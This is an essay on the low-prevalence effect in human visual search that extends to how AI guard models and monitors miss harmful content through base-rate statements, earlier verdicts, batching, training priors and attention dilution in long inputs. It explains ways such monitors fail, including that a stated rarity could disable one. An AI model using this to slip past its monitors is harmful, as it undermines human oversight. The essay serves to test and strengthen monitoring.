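When targets become rare, false alarms usually fall along with hits, which suggests that searchers require more evidence before reporting a target (a higher criterion). Wolfe and colleagues tested this in a 2007 follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) summarise the result as a change in criterion with prevalence, with no change in the ability to tell targets from non-targets (d').

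Two other experiments report enough data to check this pattern. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked people to find a tool among as many as 18 separate objects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* compared the same 141 people at two prevalence levels. The values of d' and c below come from applying the standard formulas to each experiment's average rates.

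| Experiment | Prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Mitroff | 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| | 10% | 81% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| | 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| *Individual differences* | 50% | 58% | 2.0% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| | 10% | 40% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 |

In both experiments the criterion rises and sensitivity stays almost level. When converted to z-scores, Fleck and Mitroff's three results lie on a line with a slope of 1, which is consistent with a change in the criterion alone. The slope in the other experiment is about 0.8, which is also consistent with this if the evidence from targets varied somewhat more than the evidence from other items.

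The match in Fleck and Mitroff's data is partly luck. The ten participants behind those figures raised only seven false alarms at 50% prevalence, four at 10% and six at 2%, so one or two more would have changed d' noticeably.

Time on task could also have added to the misses at 2% prevalence, because that part of the experiment had 1,000 trials and the others had 200 each. But it cannot explain why misses rose from 10% to 19% between the two 200-trial parts. The order of the parts made no systematic difference.

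When prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, the searchers raised their criterion for reporting a target by about three quarters of the amount that would be best if misses and false alarms were equally bad. That was reasonable in a task where errors had no consequences, but it would be a poor policy at a checkpoint, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

### Giving up the search too soon

A criterion describes how a judge responds to the evidence, but a searcher also has to decide how much evidence to collect. Someone checking a suitcase looks at one object after another and at some point decides that there is nothing to find. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that rarity changes two settings:

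- The identification threshold is the evidence a searcher demands before calling an object a target. It rises when targets are rare.
- The quitting threshold is how long a searcher keeps looking before answering that there is no target. It falls when targets are rare.

Response times are the main reason for adding the quitting threshold. In Wolfe and Van Wert's experiments, people answered "absent" faster as targets became rarer, but the time they took to report a target stayed the same. Prevalence changed their criterion but not d'. When targets were very common, people made more false alarms and fewer misses. An overall criterion can account for the errors, but Wolfe and Van Wert conclude that it cannot account for the whole pattern of results.

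The calculation in the table shows how d' can stay level even though someone who stops early has seen less of the picture. It uses invented figures for a picture of 12 objects, chosen to give miss rates of 7% and 30% in the top and bottom rows, and assumes that the searcher judges each object separately.

| | Targets looked at | Recognised when looked at | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
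| Common targets | 98% | 95% | 93% | 3.0% | 3.4 |
| Quits sooner | 82% | 95% | 78% | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Demands more evidence | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 |
| Does both | 82% | 85% | 70% | 0.3% | 3.2 |

Quitting sooner lowers d', because the searcher loses many hits and avoids few false alarms. Demanding more evidence for each object raises d' slightly. When the searcher does both, the two effects largely cancel out, so a steady d' for whole pictures doesn't prove that the searcher is collecting as much information as before. If the searcher is quitting sooner, an instruction to report anything doubtful won't help with objects they never look at.

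Radiology researchers have long used eye trackers to sort missed targets into those the reader never looked at, those the reader looked at for less than about half a second, and those the reader examined and dismissed. Wolfe reports that the three were traditionally thought to be about equally common. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* likewise attributes more than a third of missed cancers to readers who never looked at the area around the tumour.

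Both thresholds show up in eye movements when targets are rare. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which most misses happened because people gave up before their eyes reached the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews further studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects and took longer to reach the target. Once they looked at it, they were also slower to identify it and more likely to dismiss it. *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion* (Collins and Schmidt, 2026) also cites people's failure to recognise rare targets they are looking at directly.

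### Whether people miss targets or press the wrong key

Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation. After hundreds of pictures without a tool, people may press the key for "absent" out of habit, then realise a moment later that they saw a tool. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 participants press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Misses with no chance to correct | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections |
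|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The correction key removed nearly two thirds of the misses at 2% prevalence, and misses accounted for 94% of all corrections. Response times support this explanation. People without a correction key answered about a quarter of a second faster before a miss than before a hit. They slowed down after a miss even though nobody had told them they were wrong, so they probably knew on some trials that they had made a mistake.

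These results show that hasty responses caused many of the misses in this task. They are weaker evidence for Fleck and Mitroff's broader conclusion that prevalence has no effect once people can correct themselves. Even after corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. False alarms in the same group fell from 0.8% to 0.03%, which suggests a higher criterion for reporting a target, although a habit of pressing "absent" would also reduce accidental presses of "present".

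The 2007 follow-up had already found that when "speeding tickets" for very fast answers made people slow down, they still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people might simply have waited before starting to search, or that the delay might have been too short to overcome the habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe answered in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*.

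The eye-movement evidence helps explain the disagreement, because people can correct a slip only if they noticed the target, and many rare targets go unseen. The tools in Fleck and Mitroff's pictures were easier to notice than a weapon in a suitcase because no object overlapped another. Slips may therefore account for a large share of misses when targets are obvious and people answer every few seconds, and a smaller share when targets are hard to make out.

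### Radiologists and airport screeners

Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists to be largely immune, because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and are unlikely to answer by reflex. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists in an American hospital's breast-screening service. They chose mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without, gave them false names and records, and added them to the service's ordinary work over nine months. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case was not real.

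Nine months after that part of the study ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which were cancers, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 50% prevalence | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Clinic, about 1% prevalence | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The values of d' and c again come from the standard formulas. The clinic missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so most of the tumours were visible to someone who expected them.

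Misses rose and false alarms fell, although the fall in false alarms was small enough to be due to chance. The drop in d' from 1.8 to 1.4 could also be due to chance, since the clinic figure is based on 15 misses and 10 false alarms. If the drop is real, a higher criterion does not fully explain the extra misses, and radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues could not raise prevalence to 50% in a working clinic without the staff noticing, and a laboratory test at 1% would have required thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. However, a false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, while one in the laboratory affects no patient. That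 would encourage radiologists to recall more cases in the laboratory even if prevalence had no effect. Prevalence is still a likely cause, because other searches show the same pattern, but its effect may be smaller than the 18-point gap.

Wolfe reports that newly trained airport screeners and specialists who read cervical cancer tests also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested the screeners in 2013. Caruso and colleagues pooled the research on visual search and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

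Donnelly and colleagues point out that conditions at a real checkpoint are less extreme than those in some experiments. Guns and bombs are very rare, but screeners also look for liquids and other prohibited items, which turn up more often. Many airports' systems insert images of fictitious weapons, at a rate of 4% in one published study. A screener can also send a bag for a hand search without identifying anything in it. Laboratory miss rates for a single type of rare target are therefore a poor estimate of how many weapons get through airport screening.

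### Why an earlier radiology study found no effect

In *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2003), by contrast, Gur and colleagues varied the proportion of diseased cases among those radiologists read and found no significant change in accuracy. Fleck and Mitroff took this as evidence that low prevalence does not cause radiologists' misses.

However, Gur and colleagues compared areas under the ROC curve, which a change of criterion does not affect. In 2008 the same team reanalysed the data and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a criterion shift.

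The 2003 result is still useful evidence about the quitting threshold. Readers who skip parts of an image collect less evidence, which should lower the curve. The curve stayed stable, which suggests that these readers did not search much less thoroughly when disease was rare. They knew they were in a laboratory, so the result is weak evidence about readers in a busy clinic.

A developer who tracks only the area under the curve can make the same mistake with a guard model. If the model's scores for harmful and harmless items all drift down together, the area stays the same, but a fixed alarm threshold catches far fewer harmful items.

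### When people start to see rare things everywhere

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people readier to report a target (a lower criterion, in signal detection terms). *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) describes experiments in which people saw coloured dots one at a time and judged whether each was blue. When blue dots became less common, people began to call some purple dots blue. They also became readier to call faces threatening when threatening faces were rare, and research proposals unethical when unethical ones were rare.

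These tasks differ from a baggage search in three ways. People judge one item at a time, so they cannot miss something by stopping too soon. The items vary continuously, with no clear boundary between a purple dot and a blue one. Levari's participants also received no feedback on their answers, and later experiments suggest that this last difference matters most.

Lyu and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 2021 with and without feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues, people without feedback widened the rare category, while people who were told after each answer whether they were right narrowed it. Researchers then tested whether feedback also matters in search tasks.

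| Task | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Matching unfamiliar faces | More cautious | No prevalence effect |
| Finding road hazards | More cautious | No prevalence effect |
| Identifying cancerous blood cells | More cautious | No reliable change |
| Finding a T among Ls | More misses | More false alarms, no reliable change in misses |

The last row comes from *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), which compared searches where 80% of the displays contained a target with searches where 20% did. When targets were rare, the 106 people who received feedback also gave up sooner on displays without a target, but the 98 who received no feedback did not.

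Feedback probably works by teaching people how rare the targets are. When targets are scarce, feedback usually confirms that "absent" was correct, which encourages people to answer "absent" again. Without feedback, someone who keeps answering "absent" may start to wonder whether they are missing targets, and become more willing to report a doubtful one.

People can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, yet misses in their experiment tripled as targets became rarer. A message before each set of trials told participants whether targets would be common or rare, which may be why the results differ from Cox's. Radiologists similarly know from years of practice that few screening mammograms show cancer, even though a missed tumour may not be found for a year or more.

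### What the pooled evidence says about feedback

A July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compares low target prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%). People's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. Their sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations lower, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

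The criterion rose at low prevalence with or without feedback after every trial, but the rise was 0.97 standard deviations larger with it. The researchers expect almost any new search experiment of this kind to find a higher criterion at low prevalence, by 0.10 to 3.50 standard deviations. The reversal that Levari and colleagues found therefore seems to occur mainly in tasks where people sort single items into vague categories. Cox's experiment would not have qualified for the meta-analysis, because its higher prevalence was 80%.

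The size of the feedback effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86. The effect was also one of only two significant results among 24 statistical models, and chance alone would produce about one. Experiments with feedback may also have differed from the others in ways the models did not capture. Experiments such as Cox's and Lyu's provide stronger evidence because they changed only the feedback. Summary feedback at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect on the criterion, but all six of those comparisons came from a single publication.

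The other significant result was that the criterion shift was larger when the two conditions differed more in prevalence, by 0.054 standard deviations for each additional percentage point. People thus seem to adjust by degrees instead of switching into a special mode for rare targets. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, so the data are of little use for rates as low as those in breast screening.

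The average shift of 1.80 may also be too high. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which could mean that journals rejected small studies with weak results, though the researchers think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. They also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Even if the average were much smaller, the criterion would still clearly rise.

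Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory experiments that give feedback after every trial may overstate the effect in workplaces where people rarely learn whether they were right. But Evans and colleagues found a large rise in misses in such a workplace, among radiologists who already knew how rare cancer was.

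## Checking whether models also miss what is rare

Radiologists and airport screeners learn how rare their targets are from instructions, feedback and long practice. A language model could learn this from instructions that state how common harm is, from earlier items in its context, or from training data that contained few harmful examples. Anyone who suspects that rarity is causing a model's misses should first check which of these applies.

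### A guard model with no memory between calls

A screener who finds nothing for a month brings that experience to the next shift, but a guard model that receives each message in a fresh context has no record of the previous ones. Its verdict on a message can't depend on whether half of the day's messages were harmful or one in ten thousand. The service's base rate of harmful messages can influence the model only if someone states it in the instructions, adds recent verdicts to the context or retrains the model on the service's own records.

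Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave models one sentence per call, first from datasets with their original share of toxic sentences and then from balanced versions of the same data. Llama 3 caught 98.4% of the toxic sentences when 11% of the set was toxic and 98.0% when half was. In other combinations of model and dataset, the hit rate differed by up to 8 points in either direction. Since each call contained a single sentence, these differences must come from something other than rarity, such as which sentences were in each set. For the same reason, rarity can't explain the misses in *LongGuard*.

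Rarity can still affect such a system through the people who run it. A guard model might catch 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If half the messages are harmful, 95% of its alarms are correct. If one in a thousand is harmful, a million messages produce 900 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. An operator who receives that many false alarms may raise the threshold. The system will then catch a smaller share of harmful messages even though the model itself has not changed, so the cause would appear in the settings log but not in any test of the model.

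### Telling a model how common something is

In the experiment on whether people or AI had written German texts, Laubrock tested the effect of stating a base rate. An added sentence said that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The models were six open base models, which have only learned to predict text, and their assistant versions, which had further training.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text regardless of the stated share. Sensitivity (d') changed less, and in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough to measure both well, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d' in only three.

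Bayes' rule gives the ideal size of the shift. Going from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds of "AI" from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, so a judge who believes the sentence should multiply those odds by 16 for every text, a shift of 2.77 in natural log odds.

| | Odds of "AI" multiplied by | Log shift, relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 16 | 100% |
| Six base models | 1.2 to 4 | 6% to 51% |
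| Five of the six assistants | 39 to 56,000 | 130% to 390% |
| The sixth assistant, OLMo 3 Think | 3.4 | 44% |

People also tend to shift their criterion too little. In Fleck and Mitroff's tool-search task, they made about three quarters of the best shift. The base models fell further short than people did, while most of the assistants shifted too far. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison.

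The size of the overshoot is uncertain. When Laubrock rewrote the sentence to name the human share first, the shift in one assistant, Gemma 3 4B, fell by almost half. The assistants also gave more extreme odds in general, so part of the overshoot reflects that tendency rather than a special weight on the base rate.

If the result carries over to judging harm, truthfully telling a monitor that harm is rare could disable it. For example, a record might be 150 times more likely to come from a harmful session than from a harmless one. An ideal judge who knows that 1% of sessions are harmful divides 150 by 99, gets odds of 1.5 to 1 that the session is harmful, and raises the alarm. A model that overweights the base rate by 30% on the log scale divides by about 390 instead and does not raise the alarm. A statement about rarity is also the easiest of these causes to test, because removing it from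 the instructions takes a minute.

### Showing a model a run of earlier verdicts

The bookkeeper's agent has hundreds of harmless requests in its context, but no sentence about base rates. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether such a history changes a model's verdict. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either at the start of a conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

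The history changed the most common answer in 15% of cases. Temkit reports an effect size of −0.17 (the mean shift divided by the spread of the shifts). The effect size was −0.36 for items on which a model's answers had been most divided in clean conversations, and −0.15 for items on which they had been unanimous. Fifty turns had the same average effect as five, but this did not hold for every model. In a follow-up on code review, the probability of "yes" in Llama 3.2 3B kept rising between 5 and 50 turns.

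Temkit describes verdicts as following the history, with an extra pull towards "no". But its score counts movement towards "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and towards "no" after a mostly "no" or balanced one, so the published averages look different when converted back into answers.

| Earlier answers | Change in the share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 90% "no" | Up 11 points |
| Half and half | Up 10 points |
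| 90% "yes" | Up 5 points |

Every kind of history made "yes" more common, and the measured word probabilities are consistent with this. In clean conversations about code, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 13%, and both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories raised it. The score counts these two shifts in opposite directions, so the overall effect size, which averages them, is best read as a rough sign that the answers shifted.

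In all three tasks, "yes" clears the item and "no" raises an alarm. A history with few alarms suppressed further alarms the least, whereas it should have suppressed them the most if the models had behaved like human searchers. Temkit's data thus show models becoming more lenient after any run of verdicts, but they are poor evidence that models miss harm because it has been rare.

In the paper's regression, clearly bad items shifted by less than half a point after a balanced or mostly "yes" history, so any leniency would matter mainly in borderline cases.

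Most of the effect came from the earlier verdicts, not the extra text. When Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts with 50 trivia questions and answers, the fall in "no" answers about code shrank from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. The 5-point fall could be chance, and all these figures are rough because they come from only 21 pieces of code.

### Verdicts that move away from the previous one

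Two studies from October 2026 examined batches, in which a model receives many items in one prompt and judges them in order. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that immediately followed an acceptance.

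Some of that gap arises because each batch contains every proposal once, so an acceptance uses up a good proposal and leaves a slightly weaker set. If the verdict on each proposal never varied, this alone would produce a gap of 3.4 points. But when Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that estimates the quality of each proposal separately, they still found that an acceptance made the next one less likely in all three judges. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect lasted for three verdicts.

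A monitor that behaved this way would become more likely to raise an alarm after a string of "safe" verdicts, the reverse of the human prevalence effect. People sometimes do this too. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research showing that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tend to avoid long streaks of the same decision.

Xie and Alanwar's own experiment is closer to a safety check, because one of its tasks was rating harm in social media comments. Five open models judged 2,000 comments one at a time and in random batches of 25. Moving a comment to a different batch changed 13% to 16% of decisions, compared with 4% to 7% for trivial changes such as renaming the items.

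Batching made some models flag far fewer comments.

| Model | Flagged alone | Flagged in a batch | Area under the ROC curve, alone | In a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 49% | 31% | 0.827 | 0.835 |
| Granite | 59% | 43% | 0.824 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 60% | 0.781 | 0.777 |
| GLM-4 | 48% | 48% | 0.805 | 0.772 |

Gemma-4 and Granite flagged fewer comments but separated harmful from harmless ones as well as before, so their thresholds had risen. Rarity did not cause this, because the batches were random samples of the same comments, about half of which the models flagged when judging them one at a time. Someone who saw only the drop in flags could easily have mistaken it for a prevalence effect.

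Xie and Alanwar edited the model's answers partway through to test how neighbouring items influence its decisions. Replacing only its earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions across two tasks, judging harm and grading students' answers. Replacing only the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. A run of "safe" verdicts and a run of harmless texts can therefore each affect the next decision, and a test that varies both at once cannot separate their effects.

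Older research found a bias in the direction the prevalence effect would predict. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues described majority-label bias, a model's tendency to favour the label that appears most often in the worked examples in its prompt. Temkit cites later studies in which this bias persisted across model sizes, although very large numbers of examples partly overcame it.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two directions. The researchers added labelled examples to a prompt one at a time and measured how the model's general leaning between the labels changed. The lower the probability the model had given a label, the further its leaning moved towards that label. A separate effect pulled predictions away from recent labels. On this account, each "safe" example in a long run has little influence because it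 is expected, while a single "unsafe" example in that run could have a large influence. However, worked examples come with correct labels from outside, so a model's own verdicts may have a different effect.

### Training on data with few harmful examples

If a guard model starts afresh each time, with no base rate in its instructions and no earlier verdicts in its context, it can have learned that harm is rare only from its training. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities combines the evidence in the text with the share of harmful examples in its training data, p:

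log-odds of harm = log of the likelihood ratio + ln(p/(1 − p))

With balanced training data, the last term is zero. With 5% harmful examples it is −2.94, so a text must be 19 times as likely among harmful examples as among benign ones before the model puts the chance of harm at 50%. Training fixes this term, so it would not change with the traffic, and it would make the model miss more harm from the first day, at every length. An operator who can see the model's probabilities can cancel it by lowering the threshold.

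There is little direct evidence that this happens in safety checks. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that models have an implicit estimate of how common harm is. If so, the estimate was too high in the models they tested. Given one sentence at a time, Llama 3 flagged 71% of a dataset in which 38% was hate speech, and 37% of one in which 11% was toxic. Tan and colleagues describe another inherited bias, towards label words that were common in the model's original training text. This bias could favour "safe" over "unsafe" for reasons unrelated to harm.

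Laubrock found that adding about 2,000 labelled news articles to a training set of 20,000 ordinary conversations improved one model's verdicts on newspaper and textbook passages and reversed its ranking of chat messages. But the share of each label stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of rarity. A developer could test that by training copies of one guard model on two datasets of equal size, one with 5% harmful examples and the other with 50%, and checking whether the copies' ROC curves match.

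### Harmful sentences in a numbered list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser's main experiment comes closest to testing rarity and harm together. They gave Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each list, and the lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens. They used 128 random lists for each setting.

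The hit rate rose with the share of harmful sentences at every length. The paper's summary reports a peak when a quarter of the list is harmful, based on a score that averages performance on harmful and harmless sentences. As the harmful share increased from there to 50%, the hit rate kept rising, but the models became worse at recognising harmless sentences.

False alarms probably rose over the whole range. The models flagged roughly as many sentences as were really harmful, even when they picked the wrong ones. If the two numbers match exactly, every miss comes with one false alarm, which gives

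false-alarm rate = p × (1 − hit rate)/(1 − p)

where p is the harmful share of the sentences. At 5%, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 5.3%. At 50%, it equals the miss rate, so it would be higher than 5.3% unless the model caught about 95% of the harmful sentences.

When harmful sentences were rare, the models probably raised fewer correct alarms and fewer false ones, as human searchers do. This is the best evidence so far of a prevalence effect in models, but other things changed along with rarity. In a list of 6,000 tokens, or about 200 sentences, going from 50% to 5% harmful cuts the number of harmful sentences from 100 to 10 and lowers the harmful share of the text. Each sentence still takes up about half a percent of the list. The model may have formed an expectation of how many sentences to report, or the larger amount of hostile text in the 50% lists may have made every sentence look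 worse.

In the researchers' dilution test, adding harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones made harm rarer, lowered its share of the text and lengthened the input at the same time, so a falling hit rate fits three of the explanations for fading equally well.

The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. Their input was shuffled sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, without the structure of a real conversation. Stronger models might judge the evidence for each sentence without being influenced by the number of alarms, so the result is a reason to run the test on a current monitor, but not a prediction of the outcome.

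### Rare failures of a tool

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* set out to test extreme rarity by having three small models call the same tool repeatedly, with the call failing at one of eight rates between 20% and 0.01%. When the models were told to explain every failure immediately, their explanations were longest at a 5% failure rate, at 28 words, and were 17 to 19 words long at the three lowest rates.

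This is weak evidence about missed harm. The paper measured the length of explanations and the models' reported confidence, which it states are not measures of detection. A model that must explain a failure as soon as it occurs does not have to notice it. Random sampling also produced no failures at the three lowest rates, so the researchers forced some in a second run. In that run, the models differed in whether they recognised an unannounced failure as a failure, which is closer to a test of detection. Scoring recognition at each failure rate, with successful calls for comparison, would give both hits and false alarms.

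### A design that separates rarity, dilution and length

Most of these experiments change the amount of harmful text and the frequency of harm together. A log of earlier verdicts separates the two. The monitor receives 40 lines such as "item 12: safe", without the items themselves, followed by the text it has to judge. Changing some lines from "safe" to "unsafe" makes harm appear more common while adding no harmful text and almost no length.

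A tester can vary the other two factors independently by repeating a short harmful passage and filling the rest of the input with harmless text. A 40-word passage takes up 1% of a 4,000-word input if it appears once and 10% if it appears ten times. In a 32,000-word input, 8 copies make up 1% and 80 make up 10%.

| Factor | Settings | Expected result if the factor causes misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 20 or 2 "unsafe" verdicts among the 40 | Hits and false alarms both fall when there are only 2 |
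| Harmful share | 10% or 1% of the input | Hits fall at 1%, false alarms stay about level |
| Length | 4,000 or 32,000 words | Hits fall at 32,000 words even with the same harmful share |

Crossing the settings gives eight combinations, and each also needs matched harmless passages, repeated in the same way. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless inputs per combination, the experiment requires 3,200 verdicts. The margin of error for each factor's effect on the hit rate is then at most about 5 points.

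The last five lines of the log should read "safe" in every version, so that the most recent verdicts are the same. If hits and false alarms rise when the log shows only two "unsafe" verdicts, the monitor's verdicts are shifting away from its earlier ones, as those of Li and Ding's judges did. A version without a log would show whether the presence of earlier verdicts matters more than their content, as Temkit's results suggest.

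At a fixed harmful share, a longer input contains more harmful words, so a monitor might respond to the amount instead of the share. Two of the combinations help separate these effects, because 10% of 4,000 words (400) and 1% of 32,000 words (320) are similar amounts. If hits are about equal in those two, the amount may matter more than the share.

The tester should compare hit rates as z-scores as well as percentages. If the criterion rises enough to lower the z-score by 0.5, a hit rate of 95% falls to 87%, but one of 50% falls to 31%. In percentages, rarity would seem to lower the hit rate more in diluted text, where the hit rate starts lower, even though the criterion rose by the same amount in diluted and undiluted text.

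A log of verdicts without their texts may influence a monitor less than a real history does, since Xie and Alanwar found that both the verdicts and the texts matter. If the log has no effect, the tester should repeat the comparison with full items before ruling out rarity. Keeping the harmful share constant is harder with full items, but the tester could use two long harmful items in one history and twenty short ones in the other.

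## Finding the cause inside the model

Tests that vary only the input suggest that dilution causes most of the misses in *LongGuard*, but they don't show how. With open models, researchers can record the calculations behind a verdict, alter one of them and check whether the verdict changes. Most of this work examines attention, the process that combines information from different parts of a model's input.

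### How attention dilutes a harmful passage

A guard model has to draw on the whole input at one position, the last one before its verdict. Each of its layers contains many attention heads, and each head works in the same way:

1. It calculates a list of numbers for the verdict position, called a query, and another list for every token in the input, called a key.
2. It compares the query with each key, which gives every token a score.
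3. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. This step is called the softmax, and the results are the attention weights.
4. It adds up information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights.

Suppose a harmful passage has n tokens, each scoring s points more than each of h harmless tokens. The passage's share of the head's attention is

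n·e^s / (n·e^s + h)

If s is 3, each harmful token carries as much weight as about 20 harmless ones. The table shows the result for a passage of 50 tokens.

| Harmless tokens | Share when s = 3 | Share when s = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83% | 99% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 83% |
| 32,000 | 3% | 39% |

To keep the share at 83% as the harmless text grows 160-fold, e^s must also grow 160-fold, so s must rise by ln 160, about 5.1. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general rule that the required gap grows with the logarithm of the length. If scores have fixed upper and lower limits, the gap can't keep growing, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that every token's weight must then shrink towards zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a correction that multiplies the scores by the logarithm of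 the input's size to widen the gap as the text grows.

### From a smaller share to a missed alarm

A smaller share of attention on the harmful passage doesn't necessarily change a guard model's classification. Guard models compare a score for "unsafe" with a score for "safe", and the margin is the first minus the second. Suppose full attention on the harmful passage would give a margin of +4, and filler has no effect. As the passage's share falls from 83% to 3%, the margin shrinks from 3.3 to 0.1, but it stays positive, so the model still flags the text as unsafe.

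Now suppose full attention on filler would give a margin of −1. The margin becomes 4 × share − (1 − share), which is 3.2 at a share of 83%, zero at 20% and −0.8 at 3%. The alarm disappears at about 4,000 harmless tokens. Dilution therefore causes a miss only if the harmless text, or a leaning the model already has, pushes the verdict towards "safe".

This could explain why neutral filler hardly affected most of Liu's models, which had to retrieve a number, but badly affected guard models. The filler doesn't suggest a different number, but because it is harmless, it does support a verdict of "safe". Liu also measured attention in 126,473 trials. The attention left on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance fell, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. In one model, performance barely changed until that attention fell to about 35%,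 then dropped steeply.

The formula describes a single head with a fixed gap. A real model has many heads with different gaps, and some filler tokens score as high as the harmful ones and receive far more attention than other filler. Information from the harmful passage can also reach the verdict position indirectly, through later tokens that attend to the passage.

The gap can also change with length. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Two designs kept their attention similarly concentrated in longer text, but at 128,000 tokens one retrieved a single fact every time and the other only 9% of the time. The weaker design no longer ranked the block of text containing the answer first, so its attention was concentrated in the wrong place.

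### What happened inside six guard models

Chen and colleagues measured attention from the verdict position in six of the *LongGuard* models, averaged over all heads and layers. As the context grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention on the filler rose. In the single-head example, the passage's share of attention falls by a factor of 27 when the gap s is 3, but only 2.6 when s is 6. The measured drops are closer to the second figure, so some heads in the real models probably have a large gap.

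The margin shrank as attention on the harmful text fell, and in several models much of the margin's distribution crossed into "safe". When the harmful passage filled the whole input, attention on harmful text was higher in long inputs than in short ones, and the margin showed no consistent decline. These results fit dilution better than a direct effect of length.

Chen and colleagues also correlated the measurements across the six models and eight lengths. After they controlled for length, attention still correlated with the margin (0.65), and the margin still correlated with the hit rate (0.83). Both correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Controlling for length does not remove differences between models, so the first may largely show that models that attend more to harmful text also have larger margins. The second is nearly automatic because a positive margin means that "unsafe"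 has the higher score.

The analysis covered only harmful items, so it doesn't show whether the margin on harmless items fell just as much. Recording the margin for both kinds of item would distinguish a criterion shift from a loss of sensitivity much better than hit rates can.

### Changing what the model attends to

To test for causes, Chen and colleagues hid parts of harmful inputs that were 8,192 to 32,768 words long. The six models flagged 48% of the inputs when they were complete, 70% when only the harmful passage was visible, and 24% when only an equal amount of filler was visible.

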